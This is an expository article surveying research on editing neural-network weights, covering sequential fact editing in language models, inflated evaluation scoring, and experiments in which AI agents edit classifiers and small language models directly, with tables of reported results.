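After 300 edits, the results in the table give no reason to prefer BetaEdit. The differences appear only in long sequences of edits, and they depend on the model. On ZsRE, a dataset of true facts, BetaEdit succeeded on 92 to 97 per cent of 10,000 edits, but history-aware MEMIT came close on LLaMA3, with 93.2 per cent against BetaEdit's 96.6.

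On Qwen3 and LLaMA3, removing either of the two additions reduced success to zero by 10,000 CounterFact edits, but on GPT-J it lowered success by only four or five points. When Liu and colleagues added the projection that protects earlier edits to MEMIT and two similar editors, all three also still worked after 10,000 edits.

LLaMA3 kept most of its general ability. Its MMLU score was 57.4 per cent after 10,000 CounterFact edits, down from 60.1 after 300, while collapsed models scored 10. Locality, the share of questions about unrelated facts that a model answered correctly, fell much more, from 21.8 to 10.2 per cent for LLaMA3 and from 14.0 to 3.8 for Qwen3. Rewordings of the edited prompts produced the new answer only 42 to 57 per cent of the time. BetaEdit can therefore prevent collapse while still causing many individual side effects.

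### Distinct subjects versus a shared last word

Like ROME, all of these editors take the key at the last token of the subject's name. Liu and colleagues tested taking the key from the last token of the prompt instead, which is often a common word such as "is". Each cell shows the percentage of successful CounterFact edits after 300 edits and after 2,000.

| Where the key comes from | Protects earlier edits | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | LLaMA3-8B |
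|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | no | 22.4 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 0.0 | 26.3 / 0.0 |
| Last token of the prompt | yes | 50.8 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 0.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 |
| Last token of the subject | no | 82.4 / 0.0 | 96.0 / 0.0 | 79.7 / 0.0 |
| Last token of the subject | yes | 98.0 / 97.1 | 98.8 / 98.0 | 96.8 / 95.6 |

When edits use subject keys, protecting earlier edits prevents collapse at 2,000 edits and gives near-perfect success. It is not enough when the edits share a last token. On LLaMA3, success was then only 54.7 per cent after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000.

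Liu and colleagues attribute this to interference, because the same word ends many prompts that need different answers. In the two-key example, when the cosine between the keys is 0.99, two separate edits with opposite changes nearly cancel, leaving each fact with 1 per cent of the change it needs. A joint update that satisfies both must be a hundred times as large as the sum of the separate ones. Protection therefore stops helping, because the editor must either leave the facts mostly unedited or make a very large change to the weights.

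Interference may not explain the whole difference, because moving the key to the last token also moves the edit away from where causal tracing found the strongest MLP effects. But protecting earlier edits roughly doubled success on Qwen3 and LLaMA3 after 300 edits, so much of the loss must come from the other edits in the sequence.

Prediction rules in an image classifier may resemble the edits with a shared last token more than those with distinct subjects. An engineer might want the classifier to treat snow as road under a bus, ignore it on a roof and keep its existing response to it on a ski slope. All three edits would have snow as their key, and only traces of the surroundings would distinguish them. Edits to snow, wheels and handwritten labels would be more like edits to facts about different people. This parallel is an inference from the formula and the language-model results, as Liu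 and colleagues did not test image classifiers. If it holds, an engineer could make many edits to different concepts but might have problems after a few edits to the same concept in different contexts.

Editing several facts about one person raises a similar problem, because the subject's name supplies the same key for all of them. The limitations Liu and colleagues list for their method include making several edits to the same subject and handling long prompts that mention several subjects. Different names can also produce nearly identical keys, as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky did in early layers.

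### Testing edited models on ordinary questions

Many of the success rates above come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited language models to correct their wrong answers, then tested them as one would test any question-answering system. The questions came from QAEdit, a set of 19,249 that the researchers assembled from three existing collections. Averaged over six editing methods, single edits to Llama-2-7B succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier studies.

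They traced the difference to the scoring. Editing studies often use "teacher forcing", which feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer at every step, so one wrong word cannot lead to another. These studies also cut the model's output to the length of the correct answer and give partial credit for matching words. The table shows what happens when these aids are removed one after another, for 3,000 questions edited individually in LLaMA3-8B. Figures are percentages.

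| Test | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, cut to length, partial credit | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Model writes until it stops by itself | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Prompt also contains task instructions | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

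Yang and colleagues attribute most of the inflation to teacher forcing and to cutting outputs to the length of the target answer. For ROME and MEMIT without task instructions, nearly all of it comes from the cutting. The edited models usually begin with the right answer but then repeat it or add something irrelevant or false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model gave the intended answer, April 1st, then wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

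This failure could mislead a user who reads the whole answer, but software that needs only the first few words might work well. The failure may be partly repairable, because the edits specify an answer but not what should follow it. Yang and colleagues name reliable stopping as a goal for future editing methods.

Their results for long sequences are harder to dismiss. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, five of the six editors averaged about 2.8 per cent under the realistic test. The sixth, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5 per cent but badly damaged unrelated knowledge. MEMIT scored zero on LLaMA3 even with the lenient scoring, so the model itself had failed. ROME also failed, scoring 0.1 per cent, even though the researchers used a version that fixed the original program's inconsistent computation of keys.

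MEMIT did best when all the edits went into one batch and much worse as the batches got smaller, which agrees with the derivation of the joint update. But no editor tested in batches reached 30 per cent on 1,000 edits. In a shorter test with five batches of 20, the first batch's edits worked well at first but less well as later batches were added, and each new batch succeeded less often than the one before.

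Later work answers part of this criticism. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or BetaEdit, and their version of MEMIT probably did not protect earlier edits. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT with that protection kept working through 5,000 single edits on LLaMA3. So, at least by the score they used, the claim that editors fail within 1,000 edits doesn't hold for newer methods with subject keys.

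That score concerns the most probable answer to a short prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model stops after giving it. In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction, the probability scores after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits matched the original paper's, but the models wrote incoherent text. A fault in the program that generated the text caused part of the problem. Replacing that program brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models remained incoherent, and the researchers could not determine whether the code or the editing caused the remaining problem.

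## Language-model agents that edit classifiers by hand

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model replaces the editing formula. It inspects a trained network, chooses which weights to change and writes the new values, without computing gradients or running a training loop. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) coined the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. This small language model often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Astra traced the loops to a direction that two layers add to the model's activations, and subtracted it from 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

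Maier notes in *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that Astra made only one attempt at each budget of forward passes, and that accuracy reached only 14.1 per cent with half the budget. The edit also removed an obstacle instead of adding an ability, since a model that rarely loops barely improved. Barry found in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) that a linear program could do the same job as Astra's edit in minutes while changing an eighth as many weights, although Barry already knew what was wrong and Astra had to find out.

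The loop edit applies to everything the model reads, so it does not test whether an agent can keep a change within a scope.

### Three kinds of request

Ropinski and Kranz (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*. In some requests, they asked the agent to relabel a concept, for example to move one bird species from "land bird" to "water bird" in the Waterbirds dataset. In others, they asked it to stop the classifier from confusing one class with another, or to correct a subgroup of errors, such as misclassified sketches of one kind of object.

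The agent received five support images for relabelling requests and eight for other requests, each labelled with the class it should have after the edit. It also received 64 reference images, labelled with the classifier's current predictions, to show what should stay the same. It never saw the images, only how the network responded to them. It could run the network 20 times, read weights 30 times (up to 512 numbers each time) and make eight edits. Each edit could change up to 65,536 weights, enough to rewrite the whole final layer of any network in the study.

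The net score is success minus side effect, both measured on images the agent had not received. For relabelling, success is the share of the concept's images that move to the new class, and the side effect is the share of all other images whose prediction changes. For the two kinds of correction, success is the share of targeted errors the edit fixes, and the side effect counts only correct answers that become wrong.

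The score is the share of predictions changed on images of the concept minus the share changed on all other images. This can make side effects look small, because the concept usually has far fewer images than the rest of the data. Suppose a test set has 100 images of the concept and 9,900 others. An edit that changes 80 per cent of predictions on the concept images and 4 per cent on the others scores 0.76, although it changes 80 predictions inside its scope and 396 outside.

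### Two rows of the final layer

GPT-6 Astra changed the weights of the final layer in 291 of 292 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 296 of 308. This layer has one row of weights for each class and computes the class's score from a feature vector f(x) that summarises the whole image. Opus's change was usually confined to the rows of the old class y and the new class t, and had the form

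W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ.

Here e_t and e_y are column vectors with a 1 in the row for class t and class y, respectively, and 0 elsewhere, d is a direction in the feature space, and β sets the strength of the edit. The edit raises the score of t by β dᵀf(x) and lowers the score of y by the same amount.

This is a rank-one update. Opus built d mainly from features that were much more active on the support images than on the reference images. It typically changed 11 to 64 columns, or 2 to 8 per cent of the features. In this update, d serves the same purpose as C⁻¹k∗ in the closed-form update, but it does not fully correct for how ordinary features vary together.

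Suppose the classifier scores "land bird" 3 higher than "water bird" for the average support image, and dᵀf(x) is 4 for that image. With β = 0.5, the edit shifts the score difference by 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4, so "water bird" now leads by 1. For a bird of a similar species with dᵀf(x) = 3, the shift is 3, so its label also changes if "land bird" had led by less than 3.

Because f(x) summarises the whole photograph, d can reflect the surroundings as well as the object. Changing only two rows leaves the scores of all other classes unchanged, though t's score can still overtake them. However, a change to two class scores cannot help several classes of vehicle at once, as the 2021 snow edit did.

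### Training a classifier to be easy to edit

Ropinski and Kranz also asked whether training can prepare a network for such edits. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, makes practice edits during training. At each step, the program picks a few concepts, gives each a target class, and computes an edit for each from four support images, using one of two rules. The first rule sets d to 1 for the eight features that best distinguish the support images from the reference images. The second uses the full difference between the average feature vectors of the two sets of images, after removing every class's previous dependence on that direction.

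The program applies the edit to a temporary copy of the final layer and tests it on four new images of the concept and on the reference images. The training loss is

L = L_class + λ_e L_new + λ_l L_ref,

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, L_new penalises new images of the concept that miss the target class, and L_ref penalises changes to the predictions on reference images. The weights λ_e and λ_l set the balance. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce this loss and then discards the temporary layer. The aim is to make the network represent each concept by a few distinctive features or a clean direction. The program never rehearses the concepts that the agents later relabel, so the tests measure whether editability carries over to new ones.

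The table compares this with standard training, label smoothing (which trains the network to give less extreme scores) and Editable Neural Networks, an older method that rehearses gradient steps instead of direct edits. Each cell gives the net score for Astra, then Opus. The mean covers nine combinations of dataset, request and network, and the other columns show the three hardest.

| Training | Mean | Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Entity-30 confusions |
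|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Editable Neural Networks | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.60 |
| Edit-Ready Training | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.74 |

Preparation helped most where standard networks were hard to edit and barely helped where they were easy to edit. Edit-Ready Training did better on average than Editable Neural Networks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seven changes to the rehearsed edits also made no reliable difference, so the benefit seems to come more from rehearsing any edits at all than from rehearsing edits that match the agent's.

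Waterbirds may be hard because it has only two classes. Separating land birds from water birds does not require a network to distinguish one land bird from another, so the keys of different species may nearly coincide at the final layer. According to the joint update for two keys, separating such keys should take a large change. In ResNet-18, Opus's typical change was indeed about five times larger after standard training than after either kind of rehearsal. Opus also edited an earlier layer in five of eight runs on the standard network, compared with one of 16 after Edit-Ready Training. The rehearsed Waterbirds networks were also four to seven points more accurate before any edit, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of rehearsal.

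After the final edit, overall test accuracy was still three to four points below the unedited network's, however the network had been trained. The first edit did most of the damage, lowering accuracy by about ten points in Opus's case, and later edits reversed much of it. The 2021 benchmark, by comparison, excluded any setting that lowered accuracy by more than 0.25 points.

Each run handled one request on a fresh copy of the network, and Ropinski and Kranz leave sequences of edits to future work. The form of the edit suggests that two edits moving different concepts into the same class could interfere, because both changes are added to that class's row. The interference would be greater in networks that need large edits, unless the directions are well separated.

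### Pugs, look-alike breeds and exact rules

GPT-6 Astra passed 38 of its 58 scored editing attempts in WEBench, the benchmark by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani that supplied the formal definition of an edit. The agent could write and run its own analysis programs, but it could not fit weights to outputs and could run a network at most 50 times. A miss counts as a failure only if someone has demonstrated a permitted solution for that network.

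| Editing task | Passed |
|---|---|
| Follow a list of exact rules on strings of bits | 15 of 15 |
| Make a breed classifier assign one breed to another | 19 of 25 |
| Redirect 5 or 10 breeds to look-alike partners | 4 of 14 |
| Make a cat-or-dog classifier call pugs cats, with all else unchanged | 0 of 4 |

The rule lists come closest to answering both of the 2021 questions at once. Each rule sets the network's output for inputs in which certain bits have certain values. If several rules match, the first in the list applies, and if none match, the output must stay the same. Astra added one detector unit per rule. For the pattern 1, 0, 1, the unit computes max(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1, 0), which is 1 for that string and 0 for every other string of three bits. A second layer lets a rule act only if no earlier rule has matched, and switches off the original output whenever a rule applies.

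These edits have exact scopes and a fixed order of priority, and the grader checked them on every possible input. They are possible because the bits encode the context explicitly, whereas no pixel or feature in a photograph encodes "snow under a vehicle" as plainly. When two edits apply, the priority order selects only one, but the van in the snow with an "iPod" label needs both.

In the pug task, Astra had to find a low-rank change to one layer without seeing any photographs. The classifier's only outputs are "cat" and "dog", so no row of the final layer represents pugs, and separating pugs from other dogs would have done little to improve the network's performance in training. A breed classifier gives the editor a starting point because it has an output for every breed. Without one, the pug task is probably much harder, although the demonstrated solutions show that it is possible.

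The pass rate was lower for redirecting several breeds than for redirecting one, but only the single-breed task supplied a few example photographs, so the difference cannot be attributed to the additional edits alone. The main error was also something other than interference between edits.

### Averaging two rows where the maximum is needed

An edit that redirects one breed to its partner has to make the partner's output score highly on photographs of either breed. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analysed the error in a closely related task, in which Astra had to join 20 breeds into ten pairs by rewriting the final layer. In all ten attempts, Astra gave each pair the average of the two breeds' rows, or a blend close to it, and every attempt failed.

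Suppose the rows for two breeds are (8, 1) and (2, 7), and a photograph clearly shows the first breed, with features (1, 0). The old scores are 8 and 2. The averaged row, (5, 4), gives only 5, so a rival class with a score of 6 now wins. For rows v_a and v_b and features h, the average falls short of the stronger old score by exactly

½ |v_aᵀh − v_bᵀh|,

so the loss is largest where the network distinguishes the two breeds most clearly. Taking the larger number in each position gives (8, 7), which scores 8. Because the features are never negative, this maximum can never fall below the stronger of the two old scores.

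However, the maximum row can score inputs too high. With features (1, 1), both breeds originally scored 9, but the maximum row scores 15, so a photograph of a third breed that shares some features with each could be misclassified as one of the pair. In the reruns, the maximum passed on eight of the ten networks, and a soft maximum, a smooth version of the same rule, passed on nine.

When the researchers used a soft maximum to redirect five breeds, all ten networks passed, compared with three for Astra. So a single rewrite of the final layer could make all five changes, and Astra failed because it combined the rows wrongly. In the pairing task, Astra wrote the maximum on its own after the instructions mentioned that the features are never negative, and it passed eight of ten. Astra did not test its new layer on any images in its 80 attempts at this family of tasks.

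Newer models do much better on at least some of these problems. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani compared eight models on 30 instances, three from one task for each of ten kinds of operation, chosen where GPT-6 Astra had done worst. GPT-6 Astra had passed 43 per cent of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 97 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because it reuses the same GPT-6 Astra results that determined which instances were chosen. GPT-6 Astra had passed 59 per cent of all scored instances of the same ten tasks.

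Only three of the 30 instances involve editing, and all three come from one task. GPT-6.2 Astra must have passed at least two of them, but success on one editing task does not show that it can handle both the pugs and the redirected breeds. The jump is better evidence of progress in weight-space programming as a whole than in making several edits at once.

### Two tasks in one language model

Skianis and Likas (2026) directly tested several edits in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They gave agents 16 examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and asked them to write the task into the weights of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The edited model then had to do the task with no examples in its prompt.

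In an extra experiment, one model had to perform two tasks. The pairs were opposites with capital cities, past tenses with doubling a number, and French translation with adding seven. Every prompt had the same format and none named the task, so the model had to infer it from the input. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over both tasks and all three pairs. The last column shows the range for three kinds of fine-tuning.

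| How the tasks were written | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 84.2 | 85.0 | 82.5–83.7 |
| One after the other | 72.4 | 77.4 | 70.7–74.2 |
| One after the other, with both tasks' examples | 91.7 | – | 83.6–84.4 |
| Separately, then added | 31.6 | 56.3 | 44.7–73.6 |

Gemini's last figure is low partly because its separate edit for adding seven had already failed. But of all 11 summed edits in which both separate edits worked, nine left one task below 8 per cent accuracy.

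Edits can interfere with each other because agents often write a unit whose key detects the prompt format and whose value supplies the task. If two tasks share a format, a prompt for either one activates both edits. The key is also too narrow to detect reworded prompts reliably. When the researchers reworded the prompt, accuracy after edits by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13 per cent, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89 per cent.

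Later edits could disable earlier ones without overwriting them. In four of the six runs where the agent did not know about the first edit, the second edit changed none of the weight matrices the first had used, but performance on the first task still fell. In one of these runs, accuracy on the opposites task fell from 90.5 per cent to zero. The second edit had altered the vectors for the prompt's fixed words, so the model treated every input as a country whose capital it should name.

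Gemini did much better when the researchers told it that the model had already been edited and gave it the examples used for that edit. It compared the weights with the original model's, found the units that the first edit had used and tested them on inputs for the new task. When the first task was opposites and the second was capitals, it rewrote the keys of 12 of the 13 units from the first edit so that they stayed off for country names. It did not change their values, and it put the new task in unused units. Accuracy on opposites was then 90.0 per cent, almost the same as before the second edit.

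An agent can thus repair an earlier edit's scope when it is told what that edit was for, which a fixed formula cannot do. The evidence is limited because each combination was run only once and only one agent was tested in the informed condition. Much of Gemini's lead over fine-tuning came from the pair with French translation, where Gemini's first edit was already better.

### Finding a fault without a request

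The agents described above all knew what to change. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on vision models that might have a fault from being moved to a new system, such as flipped filters or inverted image colours. In most rounds, the agent did not know whether anything was wrong. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. Some of its failures were on models with two faults, where the first fault masked the second.

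The agent repaired 33 of 48 segmentation and detection models. A script that the researchers wrote afterwards, knowing the kinds of fault, repaired 30. On five kinds of fault that no script had been written for, the agent repaired all 15 models and the same script repaired four.
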